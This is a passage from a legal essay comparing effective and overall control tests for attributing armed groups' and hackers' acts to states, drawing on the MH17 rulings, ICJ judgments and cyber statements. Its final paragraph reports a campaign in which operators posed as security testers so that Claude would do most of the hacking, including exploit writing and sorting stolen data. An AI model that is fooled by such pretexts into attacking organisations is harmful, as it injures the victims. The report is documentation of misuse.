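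The court in Catan was right to distinguish jurisdiction from attribution, but jurisdiction establishes only that Russia had obligations to the pupils, not that closing a school was Russia's act. The court could have held that Russia failed to protect the pupils, much as the ICJ held that Serbia failed to prevent genocide. Instead it relied on Russia's continued support for the separatists, without which they could not have survived. This seems to be a test of attribution, and a much looser one than the ICJ's.

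The ECtHR was more explicit in its first decision on eastern Ukraine. Its registry's summary, *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2023), repeats that the tests for jurisdiction and responsibility differ, and adds that a state is responsible only for acts attributable to it. But it reports that once Russia had effective control of the separatist areas, the separatists' acts were "automatically attributable" to Russia. The court reasoned that a state is responsible for local authorities on its own territory, and should also be responsible for those on territory it controls abroad.

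If control of territory leads automatically to attribution, the ECtHR's test is a second test for attribution, alongside the ICJ's, as well as a test for jurisdiction. Neither the International Law Commission's articles nor the ICJ's judgments contain a rule that attributes an armed group's acts to whichever state controls the land. The analogy with local authorities at home is also weaker than it looks, because a separatist ministry is not part of the controlling state's official structure, as a town council is regardless of where the state's soldiers are.

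### The evidence about Russia

The ECtHR joined four applications from Ukraine and the Netherlands. It published its decision on the admissibility of most of the claims in January 2023 and ruled on the merits on 9 July 2025. It held that Russia had effective control of the separatist areas from 11 May 2014, the day of the referendums, until 16 September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the Convention.

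The European Court of Human Rights required proof of this control beyond reasonable doubt. It found that Russian military personnel had been active in the region since April 2014, and that Russia had deployed troops there on a large scale by August 2014 at the latest. Senior members of the Russian military held command posts among the separatists. Russia supplied weapons, fired artillery across the border at the separatists' request, and helped finance the two republics.

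Some of the evidence was more political than military. Gaiane Nuridzhanian notes in *Questions of Extraterritorial Jurisdiction in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2023) that armed group leaders needed Russia's approval to be appointed to posts in the separatist governments. Later events confirmed the relationship. Russia recognised the two republics as independent in February 2022 and signed treaties with them on joining Russia that September. A Russian law of July 2023 treated earlier crimes against the republics' interests as crimes against Russia's own interests.

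Russia made the court's task harder by giving evasive answers to requests for information and then, in 2022, ceasing to take part. The court drew inferences against it, as Judge Al-Khasawneh had wanted the ICJ to do in 2007 after Serbia withheld parts of its defence council's records. Russia's absence also made the court's task easier in a way, because nobody argued its side at the merits stage or seriously challenged the court's conclusions about the separatists.

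### From territory to complete dependence

In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights again attributed the separatists' acts to Russia, but it no longer based this on territory. It found that the separatists depended completely on Russia's military, political and economic support and were "a mere instrument of that State". It therefore equated them with organs of Russia from 11 May 2014, under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles, the rule on state organs.

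This is the ICJ's complete dependence test, in places almost word for word, including the warning about groups whose independence is fictitious. Jasmine Sommardal, on the ECHR Blog (2025), welcomed the approach as consistent with the ICJ's judgments in the Nicaraguan and Bosnian cases. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, approved of how carefully the court had separated attribution from jurisdiction. The 2025 judgment does separate them carefully, but the court presented its new reasoning as an explanation of the earlier decision, which the registry had summarised quite differently. The court also did not withdraw the idea of automatic attribution, so a future applicant who can prove control of territory but not complete dependence will probably still rely on it.

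The court needed a firmer basis for attribution in 2025 because part of Ukraine's case concerned the shelling of places that neither Russia nor the separatists held. Russia's control of the Donetsk region might explain why it answers for a prison in Donetsk, but that control is a less obvious reason to attribute to Russia the shelling of a town under Ukrainian control. If the gunners count as organs of the Russian state, their shelling is attributable to Russia wherever the shells land.

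The victims of that shelling also had to be within Russia's jurisdiction. In a 2021 case about Russia's war with Georgia, the ECtHR had held that no state controls an area, or the people in it, while armies fight over it in "a context of chaos". France and the United Kingdom asked the court to keep that approach. The court replied that Russia's attacks in Ukraine were extensive and strategically planned, so Russia had exercised authority and control over the people they affected, even where it lacked effective control of the territory. Sommardal pointed out that the court might not treat smaller or less carefully planned interventions the same way, so the exception for chaos may survive.

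### Were the separatists really completely dependent?

The ECtHR's finding of complete dependence is striking because the ICJ had refused to make that finding for the contras and the Bosnian Serbs. There are good grounds for distinguishing the Bosnian Serbs, whose leaders had resisted Belgrade's peace plans for a year. The ECtHR described no similar quarrel between the separatists and Russia, and it found Russian officers in the separatists' own command. In Nicaragua, the ICJ had not accepted that the United States devised all of the contras' strategy and tactics, whereas the ECtHR found that Russia had "wholly devised" the strategy and tactics behind the separatists' fighting.

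That finding goes further than the earlier decision, in which the court found that Russia's political leadership had "significant influence" over the separatists' military strategy. Significant influence is compatible with the separatists making some decisions themselves. In 2025 the court summarised much the same evidence and said that nothing it had received since cast doubt on its conclusion. This explains why the court kept its earlier conclusion, but not why it now found that Russia had devised that strategy entirely.

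The date is another difficulty. The evidence of dependence is strongest from the summer of 2014, when the separatists were losing ground to Ukraine's army and Russian artillery and troops helped save them. It is weaker for 11 May. MH17 crashed between these two points, and the anti-aircraft missile system that shot it down had come at the separatists' request. Groups that ask for a particular weapon clearly need their sponsor, but they also seem to have their own ideas about how to fight.

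The evidence in the judgment still supports the finding. Russian officers were planning operations from inside the separatist forces, and the court concluded that by 11 May Russia was already managing and coordinating the separatist operation as a whole. On this evidence, the separatists would easily meet the overall control test. The ICJ is less certain to find, on the same evidence, that they depended completely on Russia, because a little independence was enough to defeat Bosnia's claim.

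### Who fired the missile?

The missile was a Buk, fired from a Buk-TELAR, a mobile launcher that Russia had supplied and transported to eastern Ukraine. The ECtHR held that someone had fired it intentionally from separatist-controlled land, most likely in the mistaken belief that MH17 was a military aircraft. The court did not decide who fired it, but found that the only reasonable conclusion was that it was either a member of the launcher's Russian crew or a DPR fighter, and that Russia was responsible in either case.

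The Netherlands had argued that the missile crew was Russian, because the separatists had no trained specialists and training them would have taken years. If the crew were Russian soldiers, no control test is necessary, since soldiers are organs of the state. Under the overall control test, Russia would be responsible even if separatists had fired the missile.

Under the ICJ's effective control test, it would have mattered who decided to launch the missile. If a DPR fighter did, supplying the weapon would not have been enough to make Russia responsible, as in Nicaragua, and a claimant would have needed evidence connecting Russia to that particular launch. The ECtHR did find that separatists carried out Russian-planned operations under Russian instructions, but that finding concerned the campaign as a whole. Because the ECtHR found that the separatists were completely dependent on Russia,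 it did not have to identify the person who made the decision, whom Russia refused to name.

The European Court of Human Rights also had to decide whether the launch was lawful under the laws of war. A Buk-TELAR used alone can identify only its own side's military aircraft as friendly and classes everything else, including airliners, as hostile. The court inferred from Russia's silence that nobody had taken other steps to identify the target. It therefore concluded that the attack was indiscriminate and that Russia had violated the passengers' right to life.

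It found a second violation that depended much less on attribution. Russia had put a launcher that could not distinguish an airliner from a bomber into an area where civil flights were still operating, so it knew or ought to have known that passengers were in danger. It could have warned airlines or told Ukraine that the launcher was there, but did neither. The duty to take such precautions, like the duty to prevent genocide, applies even if someone outside the state commits the wrong, so Russia would have lost this part of the case even if a separatist had fired the missile and his act had not been attributable to Russia.

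The court postponed its decision on compensation. A Kremlin spokesman said of the judgment, "we consider it void", according to *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine*.

### The murder trial in The Hague

Dutch prosecutors charged Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky, Leonid Kharchenko and Oleg Pulatov with murder and with causing the crash. All four had served in the DPR's forces. None of them attended the trial, and only Pulatov appointed lawyers to defend him.

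The charges were for ordinary crimes, which raised the question of combatant immunity. A soldier in an international war may not be prosecuted merely for fighting, so shooting down an enemy military aircraft is not murder. The judges thought a Ukrainian military aircraft was the intended target. According to the *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*, the District Court of The Hague considered it necessary to examine immunity for all of the accused, even though Pulatov's lawyers had not raised it.

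Combatant immunity does not exist in an internal war, so the court had to classify the conflict. Because the accused belonged to the DPR, it asked whether Russia had overall control of the DPR. A passage quoted on EJIL:Talk! (2022) shows that it chose not to focus on whether Russia had itself used force against Ukraine. In its *Summary of the day in court* (2022), the court referred to abundant indications that the DPR had taken directions from Russia from mid-May 2014. The war was therefore international when MH17 crashed.

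In Tadić, the existence of an international war helped the prosecution by making the grave breaches charges possible. In the MH17 trial, it gave the accused a possible defence, that they were entitled to the protection due to Russia's fighters. The court rejected this defence because Russia denied controlling the DPR or taking part in the war, and the accused also denied the link. Meduza's *Flight MH17 trial concludes with guilty verdicts and sorrow* (2022) quotes a legal expert's account of this reasoning from the courtroom.

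The court could consistently find that Russia controlled the DPR and still deny the DPR's fighters the status of Russian combatants, because lawful combatant status also requires a militia to belong to a state. On the reasoning of the Ramallah decision cited in Tadić, fighters do not belong to a state if no government accepts responsibility for them. A better objection is that Russia's denial was false on the court's own findings, and the accused lost a protection partly because of what Moscow said. That objection does not help them much, because they had also denied the link.

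On 17 November 2022 the court convicted Girkin, Dubinsky and Kharchenko and sentenced them to life imprisonment. It acquitted Pulatov. CFTS's *Hague court finds Girkin guilty of murdering 298 people* reports that the judges found that Dubinsky and Kharchenko were involved in bringing the launcher from Russia and taking it away afterwards. The men did not have to fire the missile themselves to be guilty, and in the verdict on Kharchenko, the District Court of The Hague (2022) found that he had caused the crash "together and in association with others".

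The choice of control test did not change these verdicts. Under effective control, the judges might have classified the war as internal. ICRC's *The Netherlands/Ukraine, Classification of the Situation and Combatant Status (2014)* reproduces the passage where they explained that the accused would have had no immunity in an internal war. Under overall control, they needed one more step to reach the same result.

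### The aviation council and Russia's appeal

In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Council consists of government representatives and mostly deals with aviation policy, but it can also settle disputes about the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Article 3 bis of that treaty prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

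On 12 May 2025 the Council voted in favour of the two claimants. The Dutch government's *ICAO Council* (2025) describes the vote as a decision that Russia is responsible for the downing of MH17. ICAO announced that the claims were well founded in fact and in law and that a formal document with reasons would follow. Its announcement did not name a test of control. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) dates the Council's finding to 30 June 2025, which seems to be the date of the formal decision.

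Article 3 bis forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft, so at least on its face, Russia breached it only if the launch was Russia's own act. A duty to prevent would not require that attribution. Attribution is straightforward if the crew was Russian, but if a DPR fighter fired, the body deciding the case has to choose a test for attributing the launch to Russia.

Russia, which had withdrawn from the proceedings in 2024, appealed the Council's decision to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia's 'deplorable' MH17 appeal* quotes a Russian statement that challenges the decision on jurisdiction, applicable law, facts and procedure. Russia also maintains that the decision is not in force during the appeal. This appears correct, because Article 86 of the Chicago Convention suspends most Council decisions while they are under appeal. The case still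 seems to be pending.

The Chicago Convention allows appeals from the Council to the ICJ, so here, unusually, the ICJ can overturn another body's reading of the law.

### The ICJ and the terrorism financing treaty

The ICJ had already dealt with one case about eastern Ukraine. In January 2017 Ukraine sued Russia under two treaties, one against the financing of terrorism and one against racial discrimination. Ostiller and Court (2024) report in *ICJ rejects key parts of Ukraine's 2017 case against Russia* that Ukraine asked the Court, among other things, to declare Russia responsible for the downing of MH17. The discrimination claims concerned Crimea.

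Ukraine had to bring its complaint about the separatists under a treaty on the financing of terrorism. In 2019 the ICJ held that the treaty requires states to act against people who finance terrorism but does not cover a state's own financing of it. In its judgment of 31 January 2024, the court again read the treaty narrowly, holding that the funds it covers do not include "the means used to commit acts of terrorism, including weapons or training camps", as quoted in ICTJ's *ICJ Rejects Most of Ukraine's 'Terrorism' Case Against Russia* (2024). Supplying the launcher that shot down MH17 therefore fell outside the treaty.

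The Court rejected four of the five alleged breaches of the financing treaty and ordered no compensation, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Russia prevails in the ICJ* (2024). It upheld the fifth because Russia had failed to investigate information from Ukraine about people suspected of financing terrorism. The Court also found that Russia had breached the discrimination treaty in how it organised Ukrainian-language schooling in Crimea.

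In its press release, the International Court of Justice (2024) stressed that the case was limited to the two treaties and that it was not ruling on any other dispute between the parties. The Court therefore did not decide whether Russia controlled the separatists, whether their acts were attributable to Russia, or who was responsible for MH17. Russia largely won on the financing claims, and some headlines presented the judgment as a Russian victory, but the judgment does not support Russia's claim that it had nothing to do with the separatists.

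### What the choice of test changed

| Body | Question | Test | Result | Did the choice of test decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, on jurisdiction | Did Russia owe human rights duties in the separatist areas? | Effective control of territory | Yes, from 11 May 2014 to 16 September 2022 | Probably not, since the court later found complete dependence as well |
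| European Court of Human Rights, on attribution | Were the separatists' acts Russia's? | Complete dependence | Yes, including the launch if a DPR fighter fired | Possibly; effective control might have failed if a DPR fighter fired on his own initiative |
| District Court of The Hague | Was the war international, and did the accused have immunity? | Overall control | International, but no immunity; three convictions and one acquittal | No; an internal war would also have meant no immunity |
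| ICAO Council | Did Russia use weapons against a civil aircraft? | None named when it announced the vote | Breach found; Russia has appealed | Unclear |
| International Court of Justice, 2024 | Did Russia breach the treaties on terrorism financing and racial discrimination? | No control test | One breach of the financing treaty, and a breach of the other over schooling in Crimea | No; the scope of the financing treaty decided the claims about the separatists |

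The ECtHR and the Dutch court largely agreed about Russia's role. Both held that Russia was directing the separatists by the middle of May 2014, two months before the crash, and both traced the missile to a launcher from Russia. Their findings were not fully independent, because the ECtHR relied on the same international criminal investigation that had led to the Dutch trial and cited the Dutch judges on several points. But the ECtHR also had a large body of other evidence about the separatist administrations, which the Dutch court did not need to try four men over the downing of MH17.

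The Dutch court and the ECtHR differed on how much independence the separatists had. The Dutch court had to find only that Russia helped run the DPR's military activity, so DPR commanders could still have made their own decisions. The ECtHR treated both republics as instruments of Russia with no real independence. The two descriptions cannot both be complete, but the difference had no practical effect because the Dutch court was not deciding whether Russia was liable.

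It could matter in Russia's appeal. If the ICJ reaches the merits, it may have to decide whose act the launch was, and it will presumably use its own tests. A finding that the crew was Russian would settle the question without those tests. Otherwise the Court would have to choose between following the ECtHR on complete dependence and requiring proof that Russia controlled that particular launch. If it found neither complete dependence nor control of the launch, Russia would win at the ICJ over an act for which the Netherlands had already won a final judgment at the ECtHR. The two courts would be applying different treaties, so their orders might not strictly conflict. But the Netherlands and Russia would have irreconcilable answers about whose act the launch was, which is much closer to what Guillaume feared than anything that happened in Tadić.

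## What limited the damage, and what did not

In the more than 27 years since the *Tadić* appeal, the courts' different control tests have never led to a state receiving two orders that it could not both obey. Even if the ICJ rules for Russia on MH17, Russia could still pay whatever the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) orders, although it would have a better excuse for refusing.

International tribunals have contradicted each other far more directly. Ronald Lauder, an American businessman, invested in a Czech television station through a Dutch company, CME. The investment collapsed, and Lauder and CME brought separate claims against the Czech Republic over the same events, under different investment treaties. On 3 September 2001, arbitrators in London awarded Lauder nothing. Ten days later, arbitrators in Stockholm held that the Czech Republic had to compensate CME, which later won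 about $270 million plus interest.

The disagreement over control has produced nothing like this. Lawyers can point to several possible reasons, some of which fit the cases much better than others.

### Courts with different defendants

The ICTY could imprison Tadić and the ICJ could clear Serbia of committing genocide without anyone having to disobey either court. This resulted from how states had set up the courts and did not depend on the judges being careful. The ICTY claimed in 1999 that overall control was the rule for state responsibility, but it had no power to apply that rule to a state.

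This is probably the best explanation for the years before 2007, when neither court had tried to accommodate the other's view of the law. In December 2005 the ICJ decided a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had brought against Uganda. It applied its own tests, found that a Congolese rebel movement's acts were not attributable to Uganda, and did not address the ICTY's criticism of those tests.

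The explanation works less well for later years, because other bodies can hold states liable and are free to use a looser test. The ECtHR came close to using one in 2023, when it treated separatists' acts as automatically attributable to Russia because Russia controlled the territory. In 2025 it relied on the ICJ's complete dependence test, though no rule about its jurisdiction required it to.

### One test for the war and another for the killings

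The ICJ suggested in 2007 that overall control might be suitable for classifying conflicts, though wrong for attribution. This division fits most of what criminal courts have done since. The ICC in *Lubanga*, the ICTY in *Prlić* and the Dutch court in the MH17 trial all used overall control to decide whether a war was international, and none had to rule on whether a state was liable for the killings.

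But the division cannot explain why so little went wrong before 2007, because the *Tadić* judges had denied that it existed. The ICC also did not need the ICJ's permission, since its pre-trial judges adopted overall control four weeks before the ICJ ruled. The ICJ seems to have accepted a practice that had already begun, and the ICTY then stopped insisting that its test also governed state responsibility.

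Cassese called it a "flimsy argument" that the two tests could coexist because they dealt with different subjects, and he wanted to see practice in which the standards differed. His objection was stronger in 2007 than it is now, because criminal courts have since used the looser standard to classify wars while the ICJ has kept the stricter one for attribution. But this practice isn't independent evidence that the ICJ was right in 2007, since courts may have treated the two questions separately partly because the ICJ told them they could.

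### Article 8 and the investment awards

A shared written rule might also have helped, since courts that disagreed about the two judgments could still cite Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles. Investment arbitration is a good place to check this because it has many cases, and the foreign investors who sue states often complain about a company or agency that the state owns. Olleson (2016), in *Attribution in Investment Treaty Arbitration*, describes attribution as central to the field. *ARSIWA, ISDS and the Process of Developing an Investor–State Jurisprudence* cites a United Nations report that the number of cases had passed 1,000 by July 2020.

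In *Jan de Nul v. Egypt* (2008), two Belgian companies claimed that the Suez Canal Authority had misled them about the ground they had agreed to dredge. The arbitrators held that Article 8 requires the state to have both general control over the body and specific control over the act. They called this effective control and found no evidence of it. The arbitrators in *Hamester v. Ghana* (2010) applied the same test to Ghana's cocoa board, which had quarrelled with its German partner in a processing venture.

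*Tulip v. Turkey* (2014) was a harder case. Emlak, a property company, had cancelled a Dutch investor's contract to build homes and shops in Istanbul. Turkey's public housing authority could control Emlak because it held most of the votes. Two of the three arbitrators wanted proof that the authority had used this power for the state's purposes when Emlak dealt with the contract, and not just to protect its money as any large shareholder might, but they did not find it. Michael Jaffe, the third, disagreed about attribution but agreed that the claim failed.

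These awards look like strong support for the ICJ, but they prove less than they seem to.

The arbitrators agree with the ICJ that general control is insufficient, but they have not all adopted the same test. The ICJ held in 2007 that a state can be responsible for a fairly independent group if the state instructed the group to carry out the operation. Read literally, the formula in *Jan de Nul* is stricter because an investor must also prove general control. The majority in *Tulip* added a requirement about the state's purpose that does not appear in Article 8.

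The awards also don't reject *Tadić*. Its overall control test applied only to organised armed groups, and a cocoa board is not one, so a supporter of *Tadić* could agree with the result in all three cases.

The arbitrators were not fully independent of each other, either. Brigitte Stern, who had argued Bosnia's case at the ICJ, sat in *Jan de Nul* and presided in *Hamester*. Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler presided in *Jan de Nul* and, nine months later, in *Bayindir v. Pakistan* (2009), where the arbitrators took a more flexible view. Pakistan's highway authority had ended a Turkish company's contract to build a motorway after obtaining the government's express clearance. The arbitrators attributed the decision to Pakistan. They said that approaches to control from cases about armed intervention or international crimes did not always suit economic disputes, and should not prevent attribution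 where the facts justified it.

*Bayindir* gives reason not to assume that arbitrators regard the question as settled. Its facts might well have met the ICJ's test too, because the government had approved the specific act that the investor complained about. That is much closer to controlling a particular operation than to giving general support.

Arbitrators can also attribute conduct to a state without reaching the question of control. *Attribution of Conduct to States in Investment Arbitration*, a study in the ICSID Reports, covers Article 8 as one of several routes to attribution, including the rule on state organs. *ARSIWA, ISDS and the Process of Developing an Investor–State Jurisprudence* cites an empirical analysis by Shirlow and Duggal of how often and how widely investment cases refer to the Commission's articles. Such counts help measure the articles' influence, but they don't show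 which control test prevailed, because arbitrators can cite Article 8 without deciding between the tests, and most never meet a case in which the choice would matter.

Lawyers have not abandoned the other view. Claimants in a case at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration centre, filed a copy of Cassese's article, downloaded in February 2022, as a legal authority. Investors like a looser test because it makes states easier to sue. The filing shows that lawyers still found the article useful fifteen years after the ICJ rejected its main argument, but not that arbitrators accepted that argument. Lawyers could also cite the article for a less controversial point, such as that instructions, direction and control are alternatives.

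### The ICJ's standing

Some arbitrators apply the ICJ's test, and the ECtHR borrowed the ICJ's complete dependence test in 2025, though none of them had a duty to do so. The ICJ's standing is probably part of the reason, since a tribunal set up for one dispute needs to draw authority from elsewhere, and the ICJ is the obvious source.

The ICTY rejected the ICJ's test in 1999 despite the ICJ's standing, and the ICC later adopted the ICTY's test. Courts seem to follow whichever court has already decided a similar question, so criminal courts look to the ICTY on classifying wars, and bodies that hear claims against states look to the ICJ. This makes it hard to tell how much of the ICJ's influence comes from its rank and how much from having decided the relevant cases.

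A dispute that the ICTY did resolve shows the difference between influence and authority more clearly. In February 2013 its appeal judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, of helping Bosnian Serb forces commit crimes. They held that his help had to be specifically directed at the crimes, and that general support for an army's war effort was not enough. In January 2014 another panel of the same appeals chamber, in *Šainović*, unequivocally rejected that requirement. The ICTY had reversed itself in eleven months on a question very similar to the one that still divides it from the ICJ.

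A shared appeals chamber is therefore valuable, but it did not make the outcomes consistent. Perišić stayed acquitted, though he might have remained in prison if he had appealed a year later.

International courts have no shared appeals chamber, so judges have to rely on good habits. Rosalyn Higgins, who had opposed sending difficult questions to the ICJ for advice, argued in 2003 that international judges should read and respect each other's work and preserve unity unless the context prevented it. Cassese similarly thought that a court dealing with law outside its field should be extremely cautious and rely as far as possible on the courts that specialise in that law. If it found their decisions unpersuasive, it should give convincing reasons for departing from them.

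The ICTY explained its reasoning at length in *Tadić*. It relied on weak precedents, but the ICJ could at least see which arguments it had to answer. The ICJ replied in 2007 in a few paragraphs and did not go through those precedents. Good habits kept the disagreement civil and fairly clear, but neither court changed its mind.

A court's promise to act in harmony with international law also does not guarantee that it will apply the same rule. In *Behrami* (2007), the ECtHR wrote that it should determine state responsibility "in conformity and harmony" with international law (quoted by Cassese). An unexploded cluster bomb had killed one boy in Kosovo and badly injured another, and the court had to decide whether the United Nations or the countries that sent troops should answer for the failure to clear it. It chose the United Nations because the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority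 and control". Under the International Law Commission's draft rule for troops lent to international organisations, responsibility depended on who had effective control over the particular conduct. The same difficulty about general and specific control had appeared in another part of the law, although *Tadić* did not cause this disagreement.

### Shared findings of fact

The two courts cooperated much better on facts. In 2007 the ICJ said it should in principle treat factual findings in ICTY trial judgments as "highly persuasive" unless the appeal judges had overturned them. The ICTY had heard the witnesses and let the defence cross-examine them, and the ICJ could not easily have done the same for thousands of events across Bosnia.

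The ICJ was more careful with earlier stages of a criminal case. It gave no real weight to the charges in an indictment, or to rulings that let a trial continue after the prosecution had presented its evidence, because judges at that point ask only whether a court could convict. ICTY judges made such a ruling against Milošević in June 2004 on charges of genocide in Bosnia. He died in custody on 11 March 2006, less than two weeks after the ICJ's hearings began, so the trial most likely to clarify Belgrade's role ended without a verdict.

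The cooperation continued in *Croatia v. Serbia*, which the ICJ decided in 2015. Serbia had accused Croatia of genocide during Operation Storm, an August 1995 offensive in which Croatia recaptured land from Croatian Serbs. ICTY trial judges had convicted two Croatian generals, partly by treating shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of unlawful shelling. The appeal judges rejected that standard and acquitted both men by three votes to two. Serbia still wanted the ICJ to use the trial judges' findings, but the ICJ gave greater weight to the appeal judgment.

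Accepting the same facts kept the courts from giving Bosnia and Croatia two official histories of the same war, but it did not narrow their disagreement about control. If two courts accept the same findings about payments, orders and troop movements and still disagree about attribution, they must be disagreeing about the law.

Relying on another court's findings also has drawbacks. The ICJ thought a prosecutor's decision to leave out or drop a genocide charge might be significant. Sometimes it is, but prosecutors also drop charges to shorten a trial or secure a guilty plea. Biljana Plavšić, a Bosnian Serb leader, pleaded guilty to persecution in 2002, and the prosecution withdrew the genocide charges against her. We can learn little from that bargain about whether genocide had happened.

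In a 2008 article on the encounter between the two courts, Richard Goldstone, the ICTY's first chief prosecutor, and Rebecca Hamilton criticised the ICJ for not demanding the full records of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council. Judge Al-Khasawneh had made much the same point. The criticism is persuasive, because a criminal court looks for evidence against particular defendants and may have no reason to establish everything a claimant must prove against a state.

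### The closure of the ICTY

The ICTY's closure at the end of 2017 did very little to contain the disagreement. The courts had already settled into separate uses of the two tests, and the Dutch court used overall control five years later. If anything, the closure left the disagreement permanently on the record, because it removed the only court that might have withdrawn the claim made in *Tadić*.

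### Compensation without attribution

The disagreement also did less harm because states sometimes have to pay for an armed group's violence even when the group's acts are not attributed to them. Bosnia received no compensation under the duty to prevent genocide, but claimants have had more success under the law of occupation.

In its 2005 judgment, the ICJ found that Uganda had occupied Ituri, the district where Lubanga's group later recruited children. An occupying power must protect people from violence by others, including rebel groups it does not control. When the ICJ ruled on compensation in 2022, it required Uganda to prove that a particular injury in Ituri did not result from its failure as an occupier. Bosnia had faced nearly the opposite burden, since it had to show that Serbia could have averted the massacre. The $325 million that the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the DRC also covered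 injuries elsewhere and harm by Uganda's own soldiers.

The choice between effective and overall control mattered less in Ituri than it might have because Uganda occupied the territory. But a government that sends money and rifles across a border usually doesn't occupy the land on the other side, and in those cases the choice still matters.

### Was there a conflict to contain?

Some lawyers think there was never much damage to limit, because the courts answered different questions. The International Law Commission's commentary gives this view some support. Bruno Simma, a judge at the ICJ when it decided Bosnia's case, argued in 2009 that fears of fragmentation were exaggerated and that international judges generally tried to avoid contradicting each other. In her 2013 book, *International Judicial Integration and Fragmentation*, Philippa Webb compared how international courts treated genocide,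 immunities and the use of force. She distinguished real conflicts from apparent ones and found more integration than fragmentation.

The conflict in 1999 was real, because the *Tadić* judges insisted on one test for both questions and the ICJ later rejected that claim. The argument that there was no conflict fits the position after 2007 much better, because the ICTY no longer needed to defend its wider claim. Simma and Webb may still be right about international courts in general, since courts can disagree on one issue and still agree on many others.

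Others think the disagreement was never contained, because the rule is still uncertain for victims and governments. Cassese gave the example of Darfur, where a UN inquiry had found that Sudan's government armed, financed and trained the Janjaweed militias, which were accused of atrocities. The government denied backing them. Under the overall control test, a claimant who also proved that the government helped plan the militias' campaign would not need separate evidence about each attack.

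This objection treats two kinds of harm as one. The effective control test makes it hard for victims to win, and would do so even if every court agreed on it. Bosnia lost on attribution because the ICJ used a strict test, and it would presumably have lost even if the ICTY had never decided *Tadić*. The disagreement between courts does harm by leaving people unable to predict which test will apply. That uncertainty is now fairly small at the ICJ, which has used the same basic approach since 1986, but it is larger before human rights bodies, national courts and arbitrators.

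The split also added to litigation. Defendants at the ICTY were still challenging overall control in 2017, eighteen years after *Tadić*. The extra work was real but modest compared with the work of trying them.

The disagreement was real, and at first it was contained mainly because the courts had separate jurisdictions. The distinction between classifying wars and attributing conduct to states became important later. Article 8 and the ICJ's standing probably helped keep bodies that hear claims against states close to the ICJ's position, but the evidence comes mostly from cases about companies, where supporters of *Tadić* had little reason to object.

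A better test would be a claim against a state, outside the ICJ, over crimes by an organised armed group that the state helped to run without controlling the particular operation. If the judges applied effective control and treated the matter as settled, that would be good evidence of convergence. If they attributed the crimes to the state because it had overall control, it would be hard to maintain that the courts had only answered different questions. The ECtHR's MH17 judgment could have been such a case, but the court found complete dependence, so it did not have to choose between the two standards.

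A count of judgments could help too, if researchers recorded the question each court was deciding, whether the group was armed, and whether the other test would have changed the result. Governments' internal legal advice would be at least as informative. If their lawyers say that training a militia and planning its campaign is legally safe as long as officials stay out of individual attacks, those governments regard effective control as settled law. If the lawyers warn that some court might apply *Tadić*, the uncertainty is still affecting decisions, even though courts have not yet ordered anyone to do two incompatible things.

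## State-backed companies, hackers and AI agents under the two tests

Governments have seldom said how much control over a militia would make them responsible for its crimes, but many have published their views on hackers. Hacking raises much the same problem, because a state can leave an intrusion to contractors, criminals or sympathisers and then deny involvement. The problem would also arise under a treaty that set an AI red line, because the treaty would bind states, while private companies build and run most of the leading AI systems. A company's breach would count as a state's breach only if a rule of attribution treated the company's conduct as the state's.

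### Control over hackers

The best-known guide to this area is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. It has no legal force. Rule 17, on non-state actors, uses Article 8's three alternatives of instructions, direction or control. For control, the experts followed the ICJ.

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a study by European and Chinese lawyers, describes effective control as control over a specific operation from start to finish, including the power to make it fail. In an example borrowed from the manual, a state secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a widely used program, oversees the work and makes sure the program reaches the intended targets. Paying hackers, giving them tools, sheltering them or encouraging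 them is not enough. A government that gives a criminal gang malware is therefore in much the same position as the United States was when it gave the contras rifles.

According to CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a collection of official statements, Brazil, the Netherlands, Norway and Ireland all named effective control as the test between 2019 and 2023. The Dutch government added that a financial contribution does not meet it. Germany wrote that a state must control "a specific cyber operation or set of cyber operations" but need not understand or influence every technical detail. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and France referred to instructions, direction or control without saying how much control they meant. Romania pointed to the case law of the ICJ and of other courts, which does not settle the disagreement.

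These statements are the kind of evidence that neither the ICJ nor the ICTY produced for its test, though they are fairly thin. Only four governments made them, all after the ICJ had ruled twice, and a high threshold suits any government that uses hackers itself. But apart from the ICTY, the only supporter of overall control that CCDCOE names is the Red Cross, which is not a state.

Some scholars want the overall control test to apply to cyber operations, because a state can help with an intrusion while staying just below the effective control threshold. Chen and colleagues think state practice might eventually create such a rule but has not done so yet. The African Union allowed for that possibility in 2024, when it accepted the customary rules "subject to the emergence of specific rules of attribution", as CCDCOE's *State responsibility* records.

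The looser test might also help less than its supporters hope. Many hacker collectives have no command structure, so they would not be organised groups in the *Tadić* sense. Others share a government's aims but choose their own targets, and like-minded allies in Bosnia posed the same difficulty.

Norway said the problem of proof concerns evidence, not any lack of clarity in the law. That seems right as far as it goes, since two lawyers can agree on the effective control test and still disagree about who carried out an intrusion. Brazil went further and said that technical difficulties must not lower the standard for attribution. A victim state might reply that a standard will deter few intrusions if nobody can ever prove that a state has met it.

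### Anthropic's report on a state-sponsored campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, detected intruders using its coding tool against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data.

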